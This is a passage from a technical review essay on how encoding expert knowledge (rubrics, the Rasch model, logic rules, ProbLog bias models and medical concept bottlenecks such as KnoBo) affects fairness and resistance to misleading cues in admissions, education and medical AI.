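This success partly reflects how the rubric was made and tested. The researchers based it on the scoring guide that admissions officers use, revised it when its results differed sharply from the officers' judgement, and then treated the officers' scores as the truth. A better check used the first-year grades in core quantitative courses of students who enrolled in 2024. The researchers raised men's grades and lowered women's, then trained the models again. Students selected using the rubric still had higher real grades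 than those selected using the embeddings, and the gender balance of the rubric's selections changed much less. But this check included only students the programme had already admitted. When the researchers judged the main study's admitted classes by earlier grades and standardised test scores, the rubric did well but didn't always come first.

It is also unclear how much of the protection against bias comes from expertise. When the researchers gave models a random tenth of the features, bias stayed near zero, while the quality of the admitted class rose as they added more features. The experts' choice of criteria seems to have mattered mainly for finding good students. Excluding the raw text may have been enough to prevent the bias, provided that what replaced it contained little information about gender.

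The swapping test can also miss bias. A model given gender-neutral text passes it automatically, because the male and female versions become identical. Yet gender was predictable from the neutral text with an AUC of 81.3%, so such a model can still favour men. The results on who got in are therefore better evidence for the rubric than its near-zero score on this test.

A more serious limit is that real prejudice may not take the form of extra points for being a man. It may take the form of too much credit for things that men more often have. The researchers simulated this by rewarding applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric model again passed the swapping test, since changing "she" to "he" does not change anybody's degree, and it admitted more women than the embeddings did. But the rubric lists those subjects, so the model learned to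 overvalue them. As the reward grew, the quality of its admitted class fell and eventually dropped below that of the embeddings. (The researchers had exempted these three features from the penalty on large weights, which made the distortion easier to learn.)

These results all come from one programme, and one family of language models did the scoring. The models scored the male and female versions of an application slightly differently on some criteria. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a bias in favour of White applicants among domestic applicants, the rubric again changed the make-up of the class much less than the embeddings did. They did not create versions with swapped racial cues, so they could not measure that bias directly.

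### A theory of test difficulty

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a simple model of how people answer test questions. It gives every person an ability θ and every question a difficulty *d*, and says that

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - d)}}$$

A pupil with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. The model assumes that a single number can describe how hard each question is, an assumption test designers have relied on for decades. It doesn't specify which questions are hard.

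AKT, a knowledge-tracing network, has this idea built into its structure. It represents each question by a row of numbers for the skill being tested, plus an adjustment for the question's difficulty. People chose this form, and the network learns the difficulties during training. Three other well-known networks (DKT, DKVMN and SAKT) receive only the skill, so they treat an easy and a hard question on adding fractions as the same.

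*Accuracy Is Not Enough*, an audit from September 2026, compared all four on two datasets. The larger, from the mathematics platform Eedi, has 15.9 million answers from 118,971 pupils. Pupils count as poorer here if their records show that they qualify for free school meals or for the extra funding that English schools receive for disadvantaged children.

| Network | AUC, all pupils | ABROCA, poorer against better-off pupils | AUC for poorer pupils, compared with better-off pupils |
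|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 | 1.8 points lower |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 | 1.8 points lower |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | 1.8 points lower |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | 2.3 points lower |
| AKT without the Rasch part | 0.766 | 0.018 | not reported |

The most accurate network had the largest gap, and removing the Rasch part eliminated both the accuracy gain and the extra gap. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger gap. When the researchers resampled the test pupils 1,000 times, AKT's ABROCA exceeded DKT's by between 0.0025 and 0.0068 in 95% of the samples. Training AKT three times from different starting weights changed its ABROCA by no more than 0.0003.

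But these gaps are small. A difference of 2.3 points in AUC means that the network ranks a right answer above a wrong one about two fewer times in 100 for poorer pupils than for better-off ones. The Rasch part accounts for about one time in 200.

AKT probably also predicted poorer pupils' answers better than DKT did. Overall AUC was about four points higher with AKT, while the gap between better-off and poorer pupils was half a point wider. If better-off pupils gained roughly as much as everyone else, the AUC for poorer pupils rose by about three and a half points. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that "disadvantaged subgroups pay part of the bill". A tutoring program that used AKT would misjudge fewer of the poorer pupils' answers than one that used DKT. Poorer pupils would be worse off only relative to better-off pupils, which matters if pupils compete,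 for example for places in an advanced class.

The gap is larger on another measure, but the Rasch part did not widen it. If the program predicts a correct answer whenever the chance is above 50%, it makes two kinds of error, and the rate of at least one of them differs between poorer and better-off pupils by 8.9 percentage points for AKT and 9.0 to 9.2 for the other three networks. The researchers prefer ABROCA because it doesn't depend on a cut-off and reveals differences between the networks. But a program that decides when a pupil may move on has to use a cut-off, so the gap of about 9 points is arguably closer to what pupils experience.

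The theory may also not be the cause of the wider gap. Only the Rasch part tells AKT which question a pupil is answering, so removing it removes that information as well as the theory. The researchers suggest that the difficulty numbers might reflect which groups of pupils tend to see which questions, but they did not test this. Testing a network that is given each question's identity but no difficulty scale would help to separate the two explanations.

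The same component had a different effect on age groups, widening the gap between them. With it, AKT's AUC for predicting answers was 1.7 points higher for children under 13 than for pupils aged 16 and over. Without it, the AUC was 0.4 points lower for the younger children.

### When the gap is not in the representation

The audit's second dataset, OULAD, has 166,875 assessment results from 19,822 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. Each assessment counts as its own skill, so the Rasch part could add little, and AKT was no more accurate than the other models. Predictions were worse for women, with an ABROCA between 0.015 and 0.019, but poverty made no clear difference.

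Even that result depended on the definition of success, which the researchers had set at a score of 70 or more. With the official pass mark of 40, the gender gap was about twice as large, and predictions were also worse for students from poorer areas. With a cut-off of 60, the gender gap was no longer distinguishable from chance.

The researchers also tried two standard remedies that involve no knowledge of teaching or testing. The first, reweighting, makes some examples count for more in training. For an answer *y* from a pupil in group *g*, the weight is proportional to

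$$w(g, y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g, y)}$$

This gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated. At the rates in the Eedi test data, a correct answer from a poorer pupil would count about 10% more than usual. The second remedy, adversarial training, adds another network trained to predict a pupil's group from the first network's internal numbers. Training then adjusts the first network to make that prediction harder.

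Neither remedy helped. On Eedi, AKT's socioeconomic ABROCA was 0.023 before and after each remedy. The only large change was on the Open University data, where adversarial training lowered AKT's gender ABROCA from 0.019 to 0.004 but also lowered its AUC from 0.839 to 0.711. The researchers could not rule out chance as the cause of the improvement, because results from a model that poor are so noisy.

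The failure of adversarial training suggests why the two studies had such different results. At full strength, it left the added network no better than chance at guessing a pupil's group, but the gap remained. So the gap probably didn't arise because the main network was identifying poorer pupils and treating them differently. The researchers suspect that the records for some groups are noisier or sparser, which no change to the representation can fix. In the admissions study, the model did identify women and used that to reproduce a prejudice in the labels. The rubric prevented this. Expert knowledge should therefore help most where a model can infer a person's group from its inputs and can match the labels better by using it.

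Averages can also hide much larger gaps. Across 195 skills on Eedi, the median ABROCA for AKT was 0.029, compared with 0.018 expected by chance, and the highest was 0.122. The gap was statistically significant in 39 skills, but the test treats each pupil's answers as independent, so the true number is probably lower. For 71% of the pupils on Eedi, there is no record of whether they are poor, so nobody knows how fair the networks are to most of them.

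One earlier audit, cited in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, found much the same pattern in Bayesian knowledge tracing, which performed nearly equally across demographic groups. This was the usual method before neural networks, and it consists almost entirely of encoded knowledge. It assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't, and it uses four probabilities: that she knew the skill at the start, that she learns it at each attempt, that she answers wrongly despite knowing it, and that she guesses correctly without knowing it.

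In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* (2025), Stinar, Lee and colleagues studied 8,549 pupils who used mathematics software. On average, Bayesian knowledge tracing was equally accurate for weaker and stronger readers, but its accuracy differed far more between the two groups on particular skills, and reweighting did little to reduce those differences.

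An invented case shows how this could happen. Suppose the model estimates an 80% chance that a pupil knows a skill. It assumes that pupils who know the skill slip 10% of the time, and that pupils who lack it guess correctly 20% of the time. After one wrong answer, its estimate falls to 33%. If the pupil is a weak reader who misreads 30% of the word problems she could otherwise solve, the estimate should have fallen only to about 65%. The same assumptions would be fair to her on a skill with few words, so the average over all skills could look harmless.

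### Fairness as a rule

The rubric and the Rasch model contain knowledge about applicants and tests. A developer can instead encode the fairness requirement itself, using the logic penalty described earlier. *Neural-symbolic integration for fairness in AI* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) does this with Logic Tensor Networks, a system that scores how true logical statements are, from 0 to 1, and trains a neural network to make those scores as high as possible.

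A fairness rule usually begins with "for every person", so the system needs a way to score such a statement. If *t*<sub>*i*</sub> is how true the rule is for person *i*, its truth for all *n* people is

$$\text{truth} = 1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 - t_i)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

The developer chooses *p*, which affects how much a badly treated pupil counts towards the score. Suppose the rule is completely true for three pupils and only 0.2 true for a fourth. With *p* = 1, the score is the plain average, 0.8. Four pupils at 0.8 each would get the same score, so training does not favour one situation over the other. With *p* = 2, the first group's score drops to 0.6 because the fourth pupil counts for more.

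Any requirement that fits into logic can go into such a system. Kestel and Kern (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, write out rules for most of the common definitions of fairness. For a school that flags pupils at risk of failing, four of them would mean the following:

- *Independence*: the school flags the same share of each group.
- *Separation*: recall and the false alarm rate are the same for each group.
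- *Sufficiency*: a flagged pupil is equally likely to fail whichever group the pupil belongs to, and so is an unflagged one.
- *Counterfactual fairness*: a pupil would get the same prediction if he or she had belonged to another group.

The results so far are respectable but no better than those of simpler methods. On three standard datasets, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez brought the groups' rates of favourable decisions together without losing accuracy. Greco and colleagues (2023) found that success depended heavily on how the system converts logic into numbers, and that the best settings only matched existing methods.

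Kestel and Kern trained a neural network to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. After ordinary training, they continued training one copy with a logic rule and another with an ordinary penalty, both meant to keep the prediction the same when a person's recorded race is changed. They compared people recorded as White or Asian, a group with above-average coverage, with everyone else.

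| Training | Accuracy | Difference in share predicted to be covered | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 79.1% | 13.0 points | 9.1 points |
| Logic rule | 79.2% | 8.8 points | 4.5 points |
| Ordinary penalty | 79.4% | 9.1 points | 4.7 points |

Both versions reduced the gaps without lowering accuracy, and their results were similar. Kestel and Kern don't claim that either did better. They argue that logic makes a rule easier to state, change and combine with others, which would matter to a public agency whose requirements change. As with any logic penalty, however, the trained network is still a black box.

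Adding a fairness rule to a Logic Tensor Network does not guarantee that the network will follow it. Kestel and Kern explain that training only increases how far the rule is satisfied, and gaps between groups remained in their own results. This contradicts *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which describes the constraints in this kind of system as satisfied "by design". Kestel and Kern's formula for equality is also lenient. If a person's predicted chance of coverage changes from 0.7 to 0.5 when their recorded race is changed, the two predictions still count as 96% equal. Other designs can enforce a rule completely, but Kestel and Kern knew of nobody who had used one for fairness.

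Changing one entry in a person's record is a crude way to imagine them in another group. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness* (Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues, 2025) also adjusts the entries that group membership may have affected. To estimate how a law school would have treated a female applicant had she been a man, it first estimates what her grades and test score would have been. This requires a causal diagram, which in this case assumes that gender and race affect both grades and test scores, which in turn affect admission. A generative model then estimates the sizes of these effects from data.

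They report better counterfactual fairness than three recent methods. But every such test relies on estimated counterparts, because nobody can observe the male version of a real woman. Heilmann and colleagues acknowledge that a method tends to look better on the counterparts it generated itself. If the diagram is wrong, the network will also learn to treat the wrong pairs of people alike.

Their system can also apply the rule separately to smaller groups, such as older women, because a rule for everybody may help one subgroup much more than another.

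### Definitions that cannot all hold

Logic can express every definition of fairness, but including them all doesn't work. Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 20 of 100 girls will fail mathematics, and a model satisfies separation, with a recall of 75% and a false alarm rate of 20% for both groups.

It then flags 42 boys, 30 of them correctly, and 31 girls, 15 of them correctly. Its flags are right 71% of the time for boys and 48% of the time for girls, so sufficiency fails. It also flags different shares of boys and girls, so independence fails too.

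A cleverer model would not escape this. If *p* is the share of a group that will fail and *v* is the share of flags that are right, simple counting gives

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times \text{recall}$$

If *v* and recall are the same for boys and girls but *p* is not, the false alarm rates have to differ. With *v* at 60% and recall at 75%, the model would wrongly flag 33% of the boys who go on to pass and 12.5% of the girls who do. The false alarm rates can be equal only if boys and girls have the same failure rate or the model never raises a false alarm. Kestel and Kern credit Alexandra Chouldechova with showing in 2017 that separation and sufficiency cannot both hold unless the groups have the same outcomes or the predictions are perfect.

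Independence, which requires a model to flag equal shares of boys and girls, is even harder to combine with the other criteria. A perfect model would count as unfair under this rule because it would flag 40 boys and 20 girls.

Real groups usually differ. On Eedi, better-off pupils got 60.0% of their answers right and poorer pupils 52.9%. In Kestel and Kern's insurance data, 72.9% of one group had coverage and 61.3% of the other. If a developer puts conflicting fairness rules into one penalty, training will produce a compromise that depends on how much weight each rule gets. Whoever sets those weights is therefore choosing between definitions of fairness, perhaps without noticing.

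A school could choose between fairness measures based on what happens to flagged children. If they get extra help, equal recall across groups matters most, because the worst mistake is to miss a child who needs help. If they are placed in a lower track, equal false alarm rates matter more. Both measures are calculated as if the recorded results were correct, so neither protects a group against label bias.

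### Describing how the bias arose

Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, try to avoid the choice. The developer writes rules describing how the records became unfair, rather than defining what fair predictions look like. The rules are written in ProbLog, a programming language in which each rule can have a probability. In their example, a bank wrongly refuses some applicants from a poor neighbourhood who could repay a loan.

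If *q* is the network's estimate that such an applicant can repay, and *r* is the share of good applicants whom the bank refuses, the program computes

$$P(\text{bank grants loan}) = q \times (1 - r)$$

Training compares this result, rather than *q*, with the bank's records. Suppose 56% of otherwise similar applicants from the neighbourhood got loans and the developer sets *r* at 30%. Training then moves *q* towards 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. After training, the developer removes the rule and uses *q* directly, so the network gives the estimate it would have learned from fair records.

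In tests on artificial data, ProbLog4Fairness came close to matching a network trained on the unbiased labels. When one group really did have better outcomes, it removed only the bias, while methods that enforce equal rates also removed the real difference.

All this depends on *r*, which cannot be worked out from the bank's records. A grant rate of 56% is consistent with a neighbourhood where 80% can repay and the bank refuses 30% of those who can, or one where 56% can repay and the bank is perfectly fair. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore do not let the network learn *r* during training. If *r* were really 10%, about 62% of these applicants could repay, but a model built on an assumed value of 30% would estimate 80%. In their experiments, small errors in *r* did little harm, but larger ones reduced both accuracy and fairness.

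The developer therefore needs either outside research on the bias or a sample of cases with trustworthy labels. Adriaensen and colleagues estimate the size of that sample with a standard inequality:

$$n \geq \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{1-\gamma}$$

To estimate *r* to within 10 percentage points (ε = 0.1) with 95% confidence (γ = 0.95), the bank would need about 184 people from the neighbourhood who it knows could repay. Estimating it to within 5 points would take four times as many. A bank can't easily find out whether the people it turned away would have repaid, except by lending to some of them.

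The team also tried a more realistic case, with records of 856 students. Other researchers had primed people to be biased against boys, then asked them to guess from these records who would pass an exam. ProbLog4Fairness predicted the real exam results better than the other remedies did, but less well than a network trained on those results. When the team scored the methods against the biased guesses instead, the other remedies appeared to be better. A school without unbiased results could make only this second comparison. It also couldn't get the bias rates as the team did, because they took them from the real results.

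The developer also has to choose what counts as bias. Adriaensen and colleagues provide templates for three kinds. One covers prejudiced labels, as in the bank example. Another covers faulty measurements, such as judging someone's employment stability by days worked in the past three years, which counts against women who took maternity leave. The third covers historical disadvantage, where the records are correct but reflect earlier discrimination. People whom employers have shut out of good jobs do default more often, and the program can predict what they would do if that had not happened.

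Whether to use that third template depends on what the prediction is for. Children who have had worse teaching are more likely to fail mathematics. A university might want to discount that difference when it compares applicants. A school deciding who gets extra lessons should not, because it would then miss the children who most need them.

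## Accuracy and misleading cues in medicine

ProbLog4Fairness only works if the developer can describe the bias in advance, but with medical images, often nobody knows what the misleading cue is. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) explains that a network may pick up traces of a particular scanner, a hospital's routines or the mix of patients it treats, and then fail at a hospital where these are not associated with the disease. *Beyond Classification* (2026) includes image borders and background textures among the misleading cues.

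Encoded knowledge might help even if nobody has identified the misleading cue, because it can restrict a network to the signs that doctors look for. Researchers have tested this more severely in medicine than in schools, by reversing the cue's link to the diagnosis between training and testing. The restriction makes networks rely less on misleading cues, but it can also make them less accurate on ordinary images.

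### A bottleneck made from medical literature

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) first tested untrained neural networks. Their features are more useful than raw pixels on everyday photographs, improving accuracy by 14.7 percentage points for one common design, but are no better than raw pixels on X-rays and skin images. The design seems to contain assumptions that suit photographs but not medical images, so the team looked for medical assumptions to replace them.

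Their model, KnoBo, is a concept bottleneck model with 150 concepts. To choose them, a program searches a medical library for the name of a disease, and the language model GPT-4 reads the passages and proposes signs to look for, worded as questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (a hazy patch in the lung). The program then uses each question as a new search until the list is full. The team tried textbooks, Wikipedia, a clinical reference work called StatPearls and 5.5 million articles from PubMed, the database of medical research, as sources.

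KnoBo also has to learn to answer these questions from an image. For X-rays, the team used 377,110 images with radiologists' reports. A language model labeled each sign as present or absent based on the reports, and the team trained 150 simple classifiers on these labels. Skin images had no such reports, so another model wrote captions for 56,590 of them.

The diagnosis is a weighted sum of the 150 answers. A language model states in advance whether each sign should count for or against each diagnosis, and training adds a penalty for departing from that:

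$$L_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\tanh(w_k) - s_k\right|$$

Here *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is one of the *K* weights, *s*<sub>*k*</sub> is its expected sign (+1 or −1), and tanh maps the weight to a value between −1 and +1. If the expected sign is +1, a weight of 1 adds 0.24 to the sum and a weight of −1 adds 1.76. A weight can still end up with the unexpected sign after training if the data support it strongly enough.

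### Reversing the cue

Yang and colleagues built ten tests, five for each type of image. In one, every training image with the disease came from one sex and every image without it came from the other, and the test images had the opposite pattern. Other tests did the same with race or skin colour, age, the part of the body, whether the patient was standing or lying down, and the hospital or collection that supplied the image. A network that used only the cue would score 100% on images with the training pattern and 0% on images with the opposite pattern, while guessing would score 50%.

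The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Ordinary" refers to ten other datasets, which the team split at random without adding a cue.

| Model | X-ray: cue holds | X-ray: cue reversed | X-ray: ordinary | Skin: cue holds | Skin: cue reversed | Skin: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, all weights trained | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Plain network, only last layer trained | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
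| Network taught the concepts, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| Bottleneck with a black-box bypass | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

The fully trained plain network lost about 64 points on average when the cue reversed. KnoBo then beat it by 41.8 points on X-rays and 22.9 on skin images. (The paper's headline gain of 32.4% is the average of these two differences.)

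The plain network did worst when the misleading cue was the image's source. With X-rays from two collections, its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 0.1% after the cue was reversed, so it had learned to recognise the collection and almost nothing about disease. KnoBo scored 52.3% on the same test, about the same as guessing. With skin images from Barcelona and Vienna, the plain network scored 10.0% after the reversal and KnoBo scored 77.5%.

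KnoBo sometimes still relied on the misleading cue. Its accuracy on X-rays after the reversal was 38.8% when the cue was age and 45.3% when it was the patient's position, both worse than guessing. Some genuine signs of disease are more common in older people, so a list of medically sound concepts can still reveal a patient's age.

These tests are much harsher than real life, since no hospital sees only sick men and healthy women. When every man in the training data is sick and every woman is healthy, nothing in the images or labels shows whether the network is supposed to predict sex or disease. The tests therefore measure which of the two a network learns to predict when the data fit both equally well.

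*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) used a milder version for chest X-rays, removing 80%, 90% or 95% of the men with fluid around the lungs and of the women without it. If the four groups start out equal in size, sex correctly predicts the diagnosis for 83%, 91% or 95% of the remaining patients. The study examined ways to measure robustness and did not test encoded knowledge, but training sets like these would show more realistically what a bottleneck can do.

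### What the restriction costs

KnoBo was less accurate than the plain network as long as the cue held, by 7.0 points on X-rays and 9.6 on skin images. Whether that is worth paying depends on how many patients break the pattern. If their share is *s*, the two models are equally accurate on X-rays when

$$7.0 \times (1 - s) = 41.8 \times s$$

This gives an *s* of about 14%, or about 30% for skin images. If a smaller share of a hospital's patients broke the pattern, the plain network would make fewer mistakes overall, but mostly on those patients. The calculation is rough because a network trained on a less reliable cue would probably depend on it less.

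On ordinary X-rays, the restriction barely reduced accuracy. KnoBo was 0.7 points behind the plain network with only its last layer trained and 2.9 points ahead of the one with all its layers trained. On ordinary skin images it was 6.2 points behind, or about six more wrong diagnoses per 100 images. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a large collection of skin images with reports, which left KnoBo worse at recognising its own concepts. Part of the plain network's lead may also come from cues that nobody noticed, since a random split leaves them in the test set, as with gender in Estonia.

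### Which part of the knowledge did the work

Of the several kinds of knowledge KnoBo combines, the textbooks mattered least. On X-rays, accuracy averaged over the tests before and after the reversal was 72.9% when GPT-4 proposed the concepts without any documents, 72.0% when they came from textbooks, and 74.3% when they came from PubMed. On skin images, all the lists scored between 77.1% and 78.4%, and the one made without documents scored highest. GPT-4 had presumably already learned most of this material.

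The radiologists' reports seem to have mattered more than the bottleneck. Yang and colleagues trained a plain network on the same concept labels, then let it use any features it had learned. On X-rays, this gave 38 of the 42 points KnoBo gained after the reversal, and on skin images about half of the gain. Learning from thousands of reports what a radiologist notices apparently made the network less likely to rely on other features. But this network was six points less accurate than KnoBo on ordinary X-rays, so the bottleneck was still useful.

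Letting predictions bypass the bottleneck removed the protection. One of the older methods in the table adds a black-box prediction to the concept-based one, and it did no better than a plain network after the reversal. It also recognised the concepts more crudely, which may be part of the reason. As in the admissions study, adding good features did not stop a model from using a cue that was still available.

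Where the concepts come from also matters. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), a network that learns its own concepts can rely more on misleading cues. In one example, a model trained on dashboard-camera footage formed its concepts around the background and ignored red lights. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds a bottleneck by copying a black-box model and names the concepts automatically. The paper warns that if the black box relies on a misleading cue, the bottleneck may reproduce it under a plausible name.

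### Tests since KnoBo

KnoBo got most of its medical knowledge from language models. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, instead asked a radiologist which diseases cause which findings. The radiologist allowed 21 of the 66 possible links between six diagnostic labels and 11 findings, and rated each allowed link as strong or weak. Training could adjust the strength of these links but could not add new ones.

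The model, XpertCausal, reasons from disease to finding. The probability that finding *k* appears on the X-ray of a patient with a given set of diseases is

$$P(\text{finding } k) = 1 - (1 - \lambda_k)\prod_{j}(1 - \eta_{jk})$$

Here η<sub>*jk*</sub> is the chance that disease *j* produces the finding, the product covers the diseases the patient has, and λ<sub>*k*</sub> allows for other causes. Suppose pneumonia produces opacities (pale patches) 30% of the time, heart failure 20% of the time, and other causes 5% of the time. A patient with both diseases then has a 47% chance of showing them (1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8). To make a diagnosis, the model uses Bayes' rule to work out which combination of diseases best explains the findings.

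Rafferty and colleagues compared XpertCausal with an otherwise identical model that learned all its links from the data, which isolates the effect of the radiologist's knowledge better than most studies do. The AUC was 0.797 with the radiologist's links and 0.763 with learned ones. A decision tree using the same concepts reached 0.736, and a plain network 0.683. Restricting the model to the radiologist's links raised accuracy here, apparently because it excluded links that were only noise. For example, the unrestricted model learned that a collapsed lung often produces an "unremarkable" X-ray, perhaps because a report can describe one part of the chest as normal and another as collapsed.

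The result has limits. One radiologist designed the concepts and links, and the team obtained both the findings and the diagnoses by searching the same reports for set phrases. All the images came from one collection, so the study does not show whether the advantage would hold at another hospital.

Urooj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Single Domain Generalization in Diabetic Retinopathy*, added expert rules about visible damage to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. Across four public datasets, they report accuracy gains of up to 5.2% on images from datasets the network had not trained on. The typical gain was smaller, and even the largest was far below KnoBo's 42 points. Gains of a few points are probably closer to what a hospital should expect, because real datasets seldom differ as completely as they do when a cue is reversed.

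A concept classifier can fail at a new hospital. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He et al., 2025) gives the example of monocytes, a type of white blood cell. In a second dataset with different brightness, a model recorded coarse granules in the cell when it should have recorded none. In a third, the cell's colour shifted from blue to pink. The experts' rule linking granules and colour to cell type was still right, but the model applied it to wrong observations.

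### Nineteen patients

Expert knowledge should be most valuable when there are too few patients to learn from. In *Knowledge-injection for small-cohort medical image learning*, Mertens, Pfister and Höhme (2026) trained a small network to recognise cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, from the MRI scans of only 19 people. They used clinical knowledge to select the input features, added a logic penalty for breaking clinical rules, and trained the network on deliberately altered examples that the rules helped to create.

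Choosing the features worked consistently better than radiomics, the usual practice of computing a large set of numerical features from a scan. The penalty and the altered examples added only small gains, and results varied greatly with the choice of test patients. If the team divided the patients into five test sets, each would contain three or four people. One changed diagnosis would then move a set's accuracy by at least 25 percentage points, so a small gain would be very weak evidence of improvement.

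Choosing features matters so much here because, with only 19 patients, useless features can look predictive by chance. Suppose a program computes 1,000 numbers from each scan, none related to cirrhosis, and 10 of the 19 patients have the disease. By chance alone, nearly 30 of those numbers would separate patients with cirrhosis from those without with an AUC of at least 0.8, in one direction or the other. If a doctor had instead chosen ten features in advance and all ten were useless, about 0.3 such flukes would be expected. With 1,900 patients, there would be practically none, even among all 1,000 numbers.

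Removing useless features prevents a network from relying on chance patterns in them. A logic penalty is less effective, because the network can satisfy every rule on 15 training patients and still base the rest of its decision on those patterns.

### Whether the benefit shrinks as data grow

In theory, an expert's estimate should matter less as evidence accumulates. If it is worth as much as data from *m* patients and the hospital has records of *n*, a sensible way to combine them is

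$$\text{estimate} = \frac{m}{m+n} \times \text{expert's figure} + \frac{n}{m+n} \times \text{figure in the records}$$

When *m* is 20, the expert's figure makes up 51% of an estimate based on 19 patients and 1% of one based on 1,900. The effect of any error in that figure shrinks in the same proportion.

If a bottleneck lacks a sign that matters, more images won't add it, and accuracy levels off below what a plain network could reach. Sutton's warning about built-in knowledge applies best in this case. But more images from the same hospital won't weaken a misleading cue either, since the cue is in all of them. Knowledge that makes up for scarce data should therefore become less useful as data grow, while knowledge that blocks a misleading cue should stay useful until the data come from places where the cue fails.

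The evidence fits this only loosely. In *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a network diagnose from the outputs of specialised programs, such as those that outline cell nuclei or find pigment patterns. They report particular gains when data were limited. In their main tests, the network scored 92.3% on lymph node slides, against 88.6% for a plain network. On two skin tasks, it scored within a point of the plain network (77.5% against 78.4%, and 91.7% against 91.2%). In the Estonian knowledge-tracing study, however, the model with rules had a higher AUC at every amount of training data, and its advantage showed no sign of disappearing.

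Large pretrained models learn from a huge general collection of data before seeing the task, so they could supply what a small dataset lacks and make encoded knowledge unnecessary. Research on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, gives some support to this. *Diagnosing Cardiac Abnormalities from 12-Lead Electrocardiograms Using Enhanced Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that adding ECG features designed by people improved a network's results for most abnormalities. *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models for Multi-Label Structural Heart Disease Screening* (2026) used such features as a baseline, and a pretrained network gave the strongest results.

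Expert knowledge is still useful for ECGs, and researchers now also add it at an earlier stage. *Knowledge-enhanced Multimodal ECG Representation Learning with Arbitrary-Lead Inputs* (2025) used a language model to extract heart-related terms from doctors' reports and built those terms into pretraining. The resulting network outperformed other pretrained networks on six sets of ECG tasks. *Domain Knowledge Based Temporal-Spatial Graph Convolution Network for ECG Recognition* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep expert knowledge: some conditions are rare even in large collections of ECGs.

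The KnoBo results most clearly separate accuracy on ordinary images from resistance to misleading cues. The plain networks in the comparison were also pretrained, and the one with only its last layer trained slightly outperformed KnoBo on ordinary X-rays. Pretraining had made the encoded knowledge unnecessary for accuracy on those images. But when the misleading cue was reversed, the same network's accuracy fell to 30.7%, compared with 58.8% for KnoBo. Pretrained models have improved a great deal since 2024, so someone should repeat the reversal tests with current models before assuming that the gap is still as wide.

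### Finding patients for a cancer trial

All of this evidence comes from stored images and recordings. Studies in working clinics are rare. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, a systematic review of systems that combine language models with symbolic knowledge such as rules, screened 2,934 records and found 21 that qualified. Some clinics use such systems to find patients for cancer trials. Checking one patient's records against a trial's entry criteria by hand takes about two hours, according to CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026), and fewer than 5% of adults with cancer take part in a trial.

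In October 2026, So Hee Ahn of the University of Pennsylvania presented a poster on a neural-symbolic tool that screens patients for a national phase III prostate cancer trial. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Neurosymbolic AI Model Improves Efficiency and Inclusivity of Prescreening Process* (2026) describes the work as a prospective cohort study, which follows patients forward in time without assigning them at random. A study registration that matches this description, listed on BiotechHunter as *Leveraging EA8191 to Assess AI-Augmented EHR Abstraction*, gives a target of 300 patients at one site and names the company Mendel AI as a collaborator.

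According to the registration, the team first lists patients who have an appointment with a relevant doctor in the next two months. The company's software extracts the trial's entry criteria from their records, with identifying details removed, and ranks the patients by how many criteria they meet. Staff then work down the list and decide who is eligible. The trial's protocol defines who may enter, so a rule copied correctly from it can't be medically wrong in the way that a rule about the causes of disease can, although the software can still misread a record.

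"Inclusivity" in the headline refers to the diversity of the patients the team considered eligible, not to how many of them joined the trial or whether the software made more mistakes for some groups than for others. ASCO AI in Oncology's summary gives no figures for speed or diversity.

The registration, as Syfrah reproduces it, uses historical controls, so changes in staff or patient mix could account for some of the improvement. The rest may not be due to the rules either, because a program that checks everybody with an appointment may find people whom busy doctors would not have thought to refer. A language model without any rules could do that too. To find out what the rules add, researchers have to compare systems with and without them on the same patients. Loaiza-Bonilla, Yost and Kurnaz (2026) made this kind of comparison between another trial-matching system and language models alone,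 and describe the remaining differences in performance between subgroups of patients as modest.

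## Whether people can understand the resulting models

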